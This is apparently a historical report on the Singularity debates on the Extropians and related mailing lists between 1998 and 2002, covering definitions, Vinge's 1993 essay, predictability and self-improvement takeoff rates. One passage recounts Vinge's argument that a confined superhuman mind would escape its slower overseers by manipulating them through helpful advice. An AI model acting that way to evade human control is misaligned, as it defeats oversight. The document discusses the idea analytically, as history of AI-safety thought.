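# The Singularity debate on the extropian and transhumanist mailing lists, 1998 to 2002

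## The mailing lists, the people and the ideas they started from

The Singularity is a predicted transition in history that would be caused by greater-than-human intelligence. Between 1998 and 2002 a few hundred people argued by e-mail about whether it was coming, how fast it would arrive and what anyone should do about it. Most of the argument took place on the Extropians list, a mailing list that sent every message to all subscribers. Most contributors were transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. Many were extropians, members of a libertarian-leaning movement within transhumanism that had formed around the Extropy Institute, a small Californian organisation. Several contributors later became known for work on the risks of superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

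### The Extropians list

Max More, an English philosopher who had moved to California and dropped the surname O'Connor, launched the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988, naming it for a metaphorical opposite of entropy. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) dates the founding of the Extropy Institute to 1992, while the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist group, dates it to 1990. The mailing list began in 1991, according to *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), a recruiting notice for the institute. More listed among the institute's goals longer lives, higher intelligence, a move off the planet and the development of artificial intelligence. He also promised readers articles on abolishing income tax and on how free markets could take over the useful functions of government. Anyone in the Singularity debate who proposed regulation, or a single power over the whole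 world, was therefore writing to an audience inclined to distrust both.

At the end of May, More (1998) announced in *META: Extropians list to become two lists* that the institute would divide the main list, which he wanted to keep open. Anyone, including anti-extropians, could join the open list and raise any topic. Paying members would have a second list, Extropians-Select, where they could work on ideas without defending their basic values each time. David McFadzean, the institute's electronic communications officer, ran both lists.

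Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who wrote on the list, remembers several of its more thoughtful regulars from the mid-1990s: Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden; the programmer Hal Finney; the economist Robin Hanson; and Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, who worked on the institute's web magazine, *Extropy Online*. Eugene Leitl, who liked technical detail, also wrote on the list, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who was still in his teens in 1998 and argued most loudly for reaching the Singularity quickly.

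The number of people who read the lists is uncertain. A thread from March 2000 was titled "328 subscribers", and Leitl (2000), in *Re: META: 328 subscribers*, wanted somebody to plot the count over time, partly to see which topics drove people away. Three months later Graps (2000), in *Re: Two Data Points don't make a trend*, estimated about 800 subscribers and 30 regular posters. The two subscriber figures may count different things, since the list also went out as a digest that bundled many messages into one. On either figure, a small group wrote most of the messages. One subscriber complained, in *Re: META: 328 subscribers - four who post*, that a few people were sending thirty or forty messages a day.

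The Singularity was not their main subject either. The archive's index for August 2000, headed *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages, a little over fifty a day. Only three of its hundreds of subject lines contain the word "Singularity" or a derivative of it. The rest concern topics such as genetically modified rice, gun laws, oil reserves, copyright and the safety of tofu. Threads strayed from their titles, so the index understates interest in the Singularity, but the debate was still mixed in with a great deal of other discussion.

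### The offshoots

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted it to be open to transhumanists of all political views and more academically respectable than the existing movement, which some critics found cultish. Its founding documents were a short declaration and a long list of questions and answers. Bostrom wrote the questions and answers, and more than fifty people commented on the drafts. The association was loosely organised until 2001, when Bostrom met the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker. Hughes became secretary, and the association adopted a constitution and incorporated.

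The Singularitarians list had a narrower purpose. A Singularitarian holds that the Singularity is desirable and works to bring it about. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced the list on the Extropians list on 5 April 1999 and opened it on 11 April. He praised the older list for its intelligence and repeated three complaints about it: too little discussion of what to do now, too few people with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. The first complaint had some basis. When a newcomer asked in April 1998 what extropians were doing about the short term, Fabulich (1998), in *Re: What about the short term?*, answered with an extract on vitamin and mineral supplements from the list's questions and answers.

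Yudkowsky approved members based on the time, brains, influence or money they could contribute. He wrote that brains were in oversupply relative to money, so he would relax the standard of dedication for any millionaire who was vaguely interested. He barred discussion of ethics and of whether a given future was desirable in principle, and sent anyone who wanted it back to the Extropians list. The split therefore separated people as well as topics, so those who had already decided to pursue the Singularity could plan without hearing the objections again.

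The SL4 list came later and took its name from "shock level four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked ideas about the future by how startling they are. Gordon Worley edited *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an introduction for readers who already knew transhumanism, which directed further questions to both SL4 and the Extropians list. He described Singularitarians as an outgrowth of transhumanism on technological more than philosophical grounds. They worked only on the technologies that would lead to the Singularity and left other advances until after it.

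### The ideas they inherited

The idea of runaway machine intelligence predates these groups. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he had given in 1962 and 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's history quotes the passage without that proviso, although much of the later debate concerned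 that condition.

Good favoured building such a machine. He opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building one early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. That deadline had almost passed by the time the Extropians took up his idea. His argument does not depend on the date, but his definition hides an assumption that a machine somewhat better at design will find improvements faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

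Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to what he called a "seed AI", a program built to understand and improve its own design. It could begin below human level, as long as each improvement made it better at finding the next.

The debaters took the idea of molecular nanotechnology, manufacturing by machines that place individual molecules, from the engineer Eric Drexler. He described it in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and in the same year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for it. Drexler wrote that the technology could turn coal into diamond, clear tumours from healthy tissue and rapidly produce vast arsenals. Machines that also copied themselves would pose a particular danger, because if the copying ran out of control they would consume everything within reach as raw material and turn it into a mass known as "grey goo". Worley thought any serious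 project would avoid grey goo because it was easy enough to prevent, and he worried more about a hostile AI.

Drexler's proposal remained in dispute. The chemist Richard Smalley held that non-biological assemblers of this kind are impossible. Bostrom replied in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but he granted that nobody could say how hard the technology would be to develop or how long that would take.

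An upload is a human mind that runs as software. Bostrom describes three steps for making one. Technicians would first scan a brain in sufficient detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and photographing the slices under a microscope. They would then reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan and combine that with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, they would run the resulting model on a powerful computer. If it worked, the upload would have the person's memory and personality. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the upload would be conscious and whether the original person would have survived.

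### Vinge's essay of 1993

The text most of the debaters had in common was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. Vinge had first written about the Singularity in print in a short 1983 magazine piece, as he notes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He made the full argument in the 1993 paper, written for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. It predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after.

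He saw four routes to it:

- computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date on the steady growth of computing power. A colleague had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been promising success in thirty years for the past thirty years, so he named specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

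The hardware evidence was much less certain than the range suggests. At an August 1992 workshop that Vinge described, participants disagreed about how far computers fell short of the brain. A minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, the smallest gap closes in fifteen to twenty years and the largest in fifty to sixty-six. Vinge, however, thought that if the largest gap was right, the Singularity might never come. In that case, engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and the hardware curves would begin to flatten in the early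 2000s, during the period of the mailing-list debate.

Vinge used an analogy to describe what would follow success. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from the lower animals. Good had called such a machine the last invention people need to make, but Vinge answered that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

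Vinge also doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine safe. Drexler had proposed confining such machines or binding them by rules, and using their results under safeguards. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of subjective time, the prisoner would surely find a way to escape by giving them helpful advice. Vinge called a mind like this prisoner's, human-like but faster, weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would be qualitatively better, and he doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would produce one human insight. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the more dangerous design. In his view, competition also made it impossible to prevent the Singularity.

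Intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence, through computer interfaces, drugs or biology, instead of building a separate AI. Vinge used the term for computer networks and for links between people and computers, the second and third of his routes. He expected amplification to be easier than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain. Most of his proposals were modest, such as allowing human-computer teams in chess tournaments or treating the internet as a joint tool of people and machines. He had hoped to show that amplification was also safer, but conceded that he could not. Amplified people might form a sinister elite, and a mind built from scratch might be more benign than a human one shaped by deadly evolutionary competition.

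### Chronology, 1998 to 2002

- **September to November 1998.** Hanson invited comments on Vinge's essay. Chislenko (1998) announced the result on 4 November: *Extropy Online* had published thirteen comments, Vinge's replies and extracts from the debate on the list.
- **April 1999.** Yudkowsky opened the Singularitarians list.
- **April 2000.** The computer scientist Bill Joy, in the magazine *Wired*, called for giving up research on the most dangerous technologies.
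- **July 2000.** Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- **April 2001.** One of those supporters, Atkins (2001), in *Re: META: To my fellow Extropians*, wrote of his anger and disgust at how far the Extropians list had fallen.
- **June 2001.** Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, on designing an AI that stays benevolent while it improves itself.
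- **2001.** Hughes, Walker and Bostrom reorganised the World Transhumanist Association.
- **March 2002.** Bostrom published a paper on existential risks, those of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

### The surviving record

The evidence is mainly the messages themselves. In June 1999 Yudkowsky heard that nobody had archived the early years of the Extropians list and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. He was told to relax by More, who had practically everything since 1991 or 1992. Public copies of the later years are on the web, and *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes about 256,000 messages from two decades searchable. Some messages in the public copies are misdated because the sender's clock was set wrong, so the folder for August 2000 appears to run from 1996 to 2036.

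Essays need more care than posts because their authors kept revising them. A magazine published a slightly altered version of Vinge's paper the same year, and Worley's answers carry a revision number. Bostrom's history, the fullest narrative of the period, is a participant's retrospective account.

Private opinions are mostly unavailable. Yudkowsky told members of the Singularitarians list to treat any post not marked public as semi-confidential, and he signed his public messages with the warning "I'm not telling you everything I think I know." The hundreds of subscribers who never posted left no record of their opinions, and Graps, who had known the extropians since the early 1990s, cautioned that many people with that outlook rarely read or posted to the list. There is also little evidence of what the wider public thought. Journalists occasionally wrote about the movement; The Observer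 (1995) described programmers, philosophy graduates and libertarians crammed into a flat in Culver City. Yudkowsky promised some data on how the average internet user reacted to the Singularity, but he promised it to the restricted list.

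## What the word Singularity meant, and whether anything beyond it could be known

Transhumanists took the word from Vinge's essay and used it in several senses. Sandberg, who kept a web directory of transhumanist ideas, wrote under *The Singularity* on his Transhuman Page that there was no clear definition. He thought most people meant a future time when society, science and the economy change too fast for anyone today to imagine the result, and when humanity becomes posthuman. He added that some people dismissed the idea as apocalyptic dreaming. In their questions and answers, the Extropians used the word for the time when technology develops fastest.

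### The discussion of September 1998

Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to examine any one point properly. To focus discussion on one person's views, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. For two weeks from 6 September, anyone could join them in debate on the Extropians list. The published record includes fifteen of the list posts, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

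The invitations went to a distinguished group that included Good, Drexler, Moravec, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, but none of these five commented. Most of the thirteen who did were already close to the movement, among them Bostrom, Chislenko, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. The others included the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen and the science fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin. The comments therefore show what well-informed and mostly sympathetic readers thought of Vinge's idea, but are a poor guide to what AI specialists thought of it.

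When the list debate opened, Hanson (1998) explained in *Singularity discussion has begun* that he would act as both editor and participant. He asked people to clarify which claims they were debating before they got far into the debate, and to offer evidence and analysis instead of declaring their beliefs. The comments and replies had already made him worry about how broad the topic remained.

### Two sets of definitions

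Bostrom's comment separated three claims that people made under the one word:

- **Verticality:** technological progress becomes extremely fast, so that a graph of it rises almost straight up.
- **Superintelligence:** somebody creates an intelligence greater than any human one.
- **Unpredictability:** people living before the event cannot know what the world will be like after it. Bostrom stressed how strong this is, since it means that such knowledge cannot be had, and not merely that people lack it at present.

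Bostrom (1997) had defined superintelligence broadly, as a mind that outdoes people in fields including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. This definition excluded a machine that excelled only at chess, but allowed for a network of computers or a mass of cultured brain tissue.

Sandberg had also found three ideas behind the word, and Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book on the Singularity, set them out in his own comment:

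- **Transcension:** people turn themselves into something completely different and unknowable, by augmenting their minds or by uploading.
- **Inflexion point:** progress follows an S-shaped curve, and this is the moment when the curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten.
- **Prediction horizon:** a date after which people today can predict or understand little of what happens, because it becomes too strange.

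Sandberg's and Bostrom's lists overlap only in part. Sandberg's prediction horizon is similar to Bostrom's unpredictability, but milder. Sandberg's transcension requires some form of superhuman mind and adds that people themselves become that mind, which a superintelligent machine would not require. His inflexion point has no counterpart in Bostrom's list. It matches the sense in the Extropians' questions and answers, since growth on an S-shaped curve is fastest just before it starts to slow.

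The differences matter if one claim comes true and another does not. Bostrom considered a world with molecular nanotechnology but no superintelligence. He expected progress there to be very fast by the standards of 1998, but denied that it would amount to a Singularity. He thought people would face huge problems in designing complex machines and would need several years before they made most things with nanotechnology. In his reply to the comments, Vinge agreed that fast progress alone was not enough, and expected progress in such a world to level off as tools and design problems became too complex.

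Bostrom also considered superintelligence without nanotechnology, and thought there might still be a Singularity. Nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, but important features of the world could change radically in a short time, especially if those features include minds and their experiences. More imagined a superintelligence whose effects the economy absorbed gradually, and he called this a "Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge treated speed as a plausible side effect of superintelligence, so he could have agreed with More about every event and still called it a Singularity.

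If unpredictability alone defines the Singularity, it had already arrived for most people, as Chislenko remarked, because they had no useful model of how civilisation was developing. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", which makes plain that the boundary depends on the observer. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, made a similar case about companies. He pointed out that reportedly no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that firms already produce things too complex for any single mind. A chief executive makes decisions after other people have done a superhuman amount of preparatory thinking. Sullivan concluded that if superhuman achievement is the test, the Singularity had already happened, through language, money, writing and law. This test does not identify a future event, because large companies already meet it.

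An inflexion point can also occur without any new kind of mind. Sandberg noted that the world's population was no longer growing exponentially, and that in most models it levelled off at around 11 billion within about a century. If technological growth slowed in the same way, it would meet the Extropians' definition, even though the world would be slowing down and probably becoming easier to predict.

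Nielsen thought that Vinge's conception needed three hypotheses. The dominant AI hypothesis was that AI would come to dominate every area in which human superiority had mattered. The incomprehensibility hypothesis was that nobody could make predictions beyond that point. The defeatist hypothesis was that new technology would then achieve anything the laws of physics allow, which made prediction pointless. He thought the first highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic.

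Bostrom asked what people should say if progress became vertical and superintelligence arrived, but they could still predict a good deal. Would that mean there had been no Singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted it answered so that people would stop talking past one another.

### A word borrowed from mathematics

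The term caused some of the confusion, because many people associate a mathematical singularity with a quantity that becomes infinite. Benford objected that a "resistive term" can always remove such a singularity, meaning that friction and failures would limit any runaway. Peter McCluskey, another of the thirteen, thought the word encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to replace a realistic S-shaped curve with a sudden vertical step. He suggested renaming the event "the transcendence".

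Vinge accepted most of this. He had never meant that anything would become infinite, and he agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. He had meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. The graph of |x|, for example, is a V that stays finite near zero but has no single slope at its point, so a rule for slopes that works everywhere else fails there. Vinge gave the same explanation seven years later in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), where he described a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost. He liked McCluskey's alternative, although he noticed its religious associations, and he kept using the old word.

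### The goldfish analogy

In the 1993 essay, Vinge called the Singularity a point at which people must discard their old models. He wrote of an opaque wall across the future and compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. He expected so large a gap because posthuman minds might exchange thoughts at high bandwidth, copy and merge pieces of an ego, and enlarge or shrink their own self-awareness. He thought ideas such as good and evil depend on minds being isolated, with only slow links between them, and would make little sense otherwise.

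Hanson replied that minds do not form a single ranking in which none can understand those above it. Whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a vast range of claims, and restricted ones. Goldfish have useful skills but understand nothing about people because they have little or no capacity for abstraction. Humans crossed that line when they acquired language. Hanson therefore saw little reason to think that any posthuman concept would be impossible to explain to humans. Groups could handle ideas too complex for one person, as they already do. He expected foresight to fade gradually, as it always has, rather than stop at a particular date.

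This removes most of the goldfish's value as evidence, because the gap between goldfish and people includes language, a step people have already taken. It leaves open whether there is another such step above human language, and Hanson could only say that nobody had given a reason to expect one.

Yudkowsky had written that superintelligent beings, or "Powers", would think in ways that humans could not comprehend. Sullivan thought he could refute this using the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows simple rules to read and write symbols on a tape, and a universal Turing machine can imitate any other. A person with enough paper and patience can do the same. On this view, a Power would have more memory than a person and run faster, as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory outdoes one with 4 kilobytes. Both would differ in kind only from things that cannot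 imitate every Turing machine, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. Sullivan accepted that beings who thought a thousand times faster might overwhelm everyone in practice, though he thought this neither inevitable nor very likely.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called the argument "flat wrong" as mathematics. He asked readers to imagine a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than 10¹⁸ internal states could produce. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out its steps, but the human brain, which by his figure has only about 10¹⁴ synapses, could never represent the behaviour of the whole process. Carrying out steps is also different from understanding them. Someone who simulated all of another person's neurons by hand would probably never glimpse that person's thoughts. Yudkowsky called this limit the complexity barrier.

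The counterexample refutes the claim that one person could understand anything computable. It is weaker against Sullivan's considered position, because he had already granted that some ideas might be too big for a human memory. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a large enough difference in memory amounts to a difference in kind. Yudkowsky doubted that real superintelligences would use processes with 10¹⁸ states. He suggested instead that a very clever mind could write short programs so dense that no human could form a useful general description of them, but he had no proof of this.

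He also argued for a "simplicity barrier": people imagine the future by altering the present, but a superintelligence could rebuild things from nothing. This barrier has nothing to do with the size of a mind. Most facts about human life rest on evolution, everyday physics or game theory, the study of how agents with conflicting goals deal with one another. If a superintelligence replaced those foundations, every expectation that rested on them would fail. As a test, he said a forecaster should be able to explain a prediction to an AI that shared none of the usual human assumptions. The test is useful for filtering predictions, but some could pass it.

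### What people could still predict

Finney took the comparison between people and insects seriously. He wrote that insects probably understand nothing, so their failure to understand humans proves little. But evolution has given them models of their surroundings, and Finney judged that these predict human behaviour reasonably well in the terms that insects use. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom would have tried to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches live successfully alongside humans. By analogy, people might draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

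The insect analogy supports only modest hopes of predicting posthumans. Insects evolved their instincts over many generations of encounters with large animals, but no one has encountered a posthuman. An insect's model of humans also leaves out most human purposes, so a cockroach that flees from a footstep has no defence against someone who decides to fumigate the building.

Nielsen looked for predictions that would hold for any mind. He argued that calling something predictable means that some outcomes are more likely than others. Nobody could be certain who would win the American presidential election of 1996, but Clinton's victory was very probable. People can likewise assign low probabilities to some posthuman futures, beginning with those that physics appears to forbid. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past,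 which is a strong reason to think that no intelligence will do so. In 1982 physicists noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. They needed only facts known since the 1920s, so physicists could have found this limit on all future technology half a century earlier. Nielsen also cited a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which by his account neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve efficiently.

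He conceded that such limits were perhaps not the interesting part. People mostly want to know what will happen to societies, economies and governments, and he was unsure anyone could say much about those. Such limits narrow the range of possible futures but still allow both very good and very bad ones.

Bostrom was more ambitious, predicting that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he expected that economics could be used to predict some of their behaviour, though he suspected that there might be only one. He thought values were the best guide, because the first superintelligence would have its creators' values, unless they made a serious mistake, and the technology to reshape the world to fit them. There might therefore be only a few "tracks" the future could take, each leading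 to a state in which matter is arranged to produce as much as possible of some favoured value. A forecaster who knew what the most influential people would want when the first superintelligence appeared could list the likely tracks.

The proposal's obvious weak point is its assumption that creators can pass on their values reliably. Bostrom mentioned the possibility of error only briefly, but he made a distinction that the other participants had blurred. Someone might know that a superintelligence will maximise pleasure without being able to work out what physical arrangement achieves this or imagine the resulting experiences. Posthumans could be mysterious in these ways and still be predictable in many others. Yudkowsky reached a similar view. He held that the internal workings of a superintelligence would always be beyond human comprehension, but said he might bet on its outward behaviour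 following a few simple rules, since the basic questions about humanity's fate seemed to have yes-or-no answers.

Bostrom also argued that if nothing about the world after the Singularity can be known, nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect it, so nobody has a reason to try to make it turn out well. Anyone who urged people to prepare for the Singularity while calling its results unknowable was therefore undermining their own advice. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many capable people, and that Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked others for trying to think past it. He asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that doing so was "a matter of life and death" if the transition was gradual.

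A later essay, Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, gives a possible reply to Bostrom, but its example supports him. The essay uses the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's idea of singular points, such as a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible push decides which of two valleys it will fall into. Nobody can predict the outcome, and the essay concludes that people should act before events pass beyond human influence. But the person who pushes the rock knows that there are two valleys and can find out what lies in each, so uncertainty about where it will fall is a reason to intervene early. If they could know nothing about either valley, they would have no basis for choosing a direction.

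### "Qualitatively less understandable"

Vinge told the commentators he was surprised that they mainly attacked his claim about unknowability. In earlier conversations, most critics had doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, but this group mostly accepted that it was possible. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said everything else he had written was conjecture and need not be consistent.

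The new wording turned an absolute claim into a comparison. It also came close to answering Bostrom's question about the word, since a partly predictable world might now count as a Singularity. Vinge said that his intuition still favoured the strong version, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind. It would make decisions on the advice of a vast unconscious system, much as a person relies on intuition, and people could imagine such a creature fairly well.

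In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, posted on 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though "he for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of progress could produce minds and worlds that are difficult to envision now. Vinge's radical claim was that this would take a few decades and then a few years, and Hanson wanted the rest of the debate to focus on that claim.

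A smaller dispute followed over whether "horizon" would be a better word. Michael Lorrey argued on the list that nobody will ever reach the Singularity, because people become more intelligent as they approach it and can see further ahead, so the incomprehensible region keeps moving away. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would experience it this way, but he kept "singularity" for two reasons. "Horizon" suggested earlier technological changes, which ordinary people had been flexible enough to handle, while he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" also implied that the same person travels the whole way. Vinge said that an embryo becomes a child, but it would be strange to describe the child as an embryo that has moved on to better things.

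Lorrey's argument depends on intelligence amplification. The horizon recedes for people who improve their own minds as fast as the world changes. But if the first superhuman mind is a separate machine, people who remain unamplified can foresee no more than before, and Vinge's word "Singularity" fits their situation better.

### Hanson's verdict

Hanson had hoped to keep the discussion to one concept, but it kept drifting. He wrote on 11 September that many people foresaw a big, fast change, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Yudkowsky, as Hanson quoted him, had replied that Vinge's paradigm was correct but too abstract, and that it needed a specific model with assumptions people could challenge. Hanson wanted Vinge's own analysis. Yudkowsky answered, "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity." He said Hanson was treating the Singularity as an idea in Vinge's head, when it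 was an event that would happen to a civilisation and that Vinge had noticed, not invented.

He was right that an event does not depend on anyone's definition. But to argue about whether the Singularity will happen, people have to say what would count as one, and his own definition added a fourth feature, positive feedback, to the three he took from Vinge.

When Vinge repeated his two points on the list on 16 September, Hanson gave up. "O.K. Uncle," he replied. Hanson concluded that he had been wrong to assume Vinge had a concept specific enough to focus a discussion. By "singularity", Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come were not part of the concept, and Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them. This last charge was somewhat harsh, since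 Vinge had replied to all thirteen comments and had just ranked several scenarios by likelihood. But Hanson's summary fairly described what remained of the concept. Few of the participants disputed Vinge's two points, and much of what they did dispute lay outside them.

Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which each participant sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession and nobody sees the whole of it. People continued to use the word loosely after the debate. Eleven years later, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) still reviewed several different definitions. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside the "miscellaneous notions" gathered under the word and wrote about superintelligence instead.

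## How fast machine intelligence would improve itself

After the debate of September 1998, people on the list still disagreed about how fast machines would improve once they matched humans. In a hard takeoff, machines go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence in hours to months. In a soft takeoff, this takes years to a century. Vinge ranked the possibilities on 16 September, in one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, though he admitted that it was foolish to bet. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff in a network of many small linked processors. His second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle merging of humanity and its machines into one global organism. Vinge gave no calculation for this ranking, and Yudkowsky had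 come closest to offering one.

### Computers that design computers

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity", which he wrote mainly to convince readers that beings smarter than humans are incomprehensible. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted its opening on a blog about online communities. The opening says that computing speed doubles every two years, then restates the period as two years of work, and finally as two subjective years of work. The last version matters if computers do the work, because a mind that runs twice as fast completes two subjective years of work in one calendar year.

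Hanson quoted a longer passage from the essay to the list on 18 September 1998. In it, Yudkowsky assumed that computers would match human minds in about 2035 if they kept improving at the old rate. A group of human-equivalent computers then spends two years doubling computer speed. The next doubling takes one year because the group now runs twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on converges to 4, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years and computing power becomes infinite in about 2039. Yudkowsky called this projection fairly pessimistic because the machines in it become faster but no cleverer.

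The result assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each doubling needs *k* times the work of the one before. After *n* doublings the machines run 2ⁿ times as fast, but the next doubling needs *k*ⁿ times as much work as the first, so it takes 2 × (*k*/2)ⁿ years. This variation and the table below are this report's calculations and do not come from Yudkowsky's essay.

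| *k* | First four doublings, in years | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times faster) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | no finite total |
| 2.1 | 2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 | 25 years | no finite total |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 227 years | no finite total |

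If *k* is below 2, speed becomes infinite after 4/(2 − *k*) years. At exactly 2, speed grows at a steady exponential rate. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though faster machines are doing the work. Values just below and just above 2 lead to very different outcomes but would be hard to tell apart early on, because the first four doublings take 7.4 years at *k* = 1.9 and 8.6 years at *k* = 2.1.

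Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day that he had meant the original as an "introduction/illustration" of explosive growth, and "not a technical argument in favor of it". He conceded that nobody could justify extending the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as human researchers. He also said the original left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to speed up progress.

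### Hanson's objections

In his comment on Vinge's essay, Hanson disputed the assumption that improving intelligence stays equally hard. He described an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. If that task never gets harder, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so each further year of schooling eventually adds less to a student's productivity. Factory workers also improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of chips, because their design tasks had become harder too.

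On the list, Hanson found two ways to read the doubling passage. The first is that hardware improves at a rate set by all the thinking done by humanity and its computers. But the human population grew for a very long time without improving computers at all, and had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in doubling times. The second is that only the thinking devoted to hardware research counts. Hanson believed that the number of hardware researchers had grown over the previous half-century without a proportional drop in doubling times, and asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time, or that large numbers of them could have done much for computing in 1700.

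Later research supports his impression about effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate. This implies that *k* is above 1, but not that it is above 2. Suppose chip companies increase their research effort by half during each doubling of chip speed, and each doubling still takes two years. Then each doubling needs 1.5 times the work of the last, and the companies keep the pace steady only by hiring more researchers. If computers did all the research, their speed would double each time while the work grew by only half, so speed would still grow without limit within eight years. To refute the illustration, Hanson needed to show that the work at least doubles with each doubling of speed.

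His example of hiring more researchers is also weaker than it looks, because adding people differs from speeding them up. Two teams may duplicate each other's work, or one may have to wait for the other's results. A single team that thinks twice as fast avoids both problems, although its experiments may still take as long as before.

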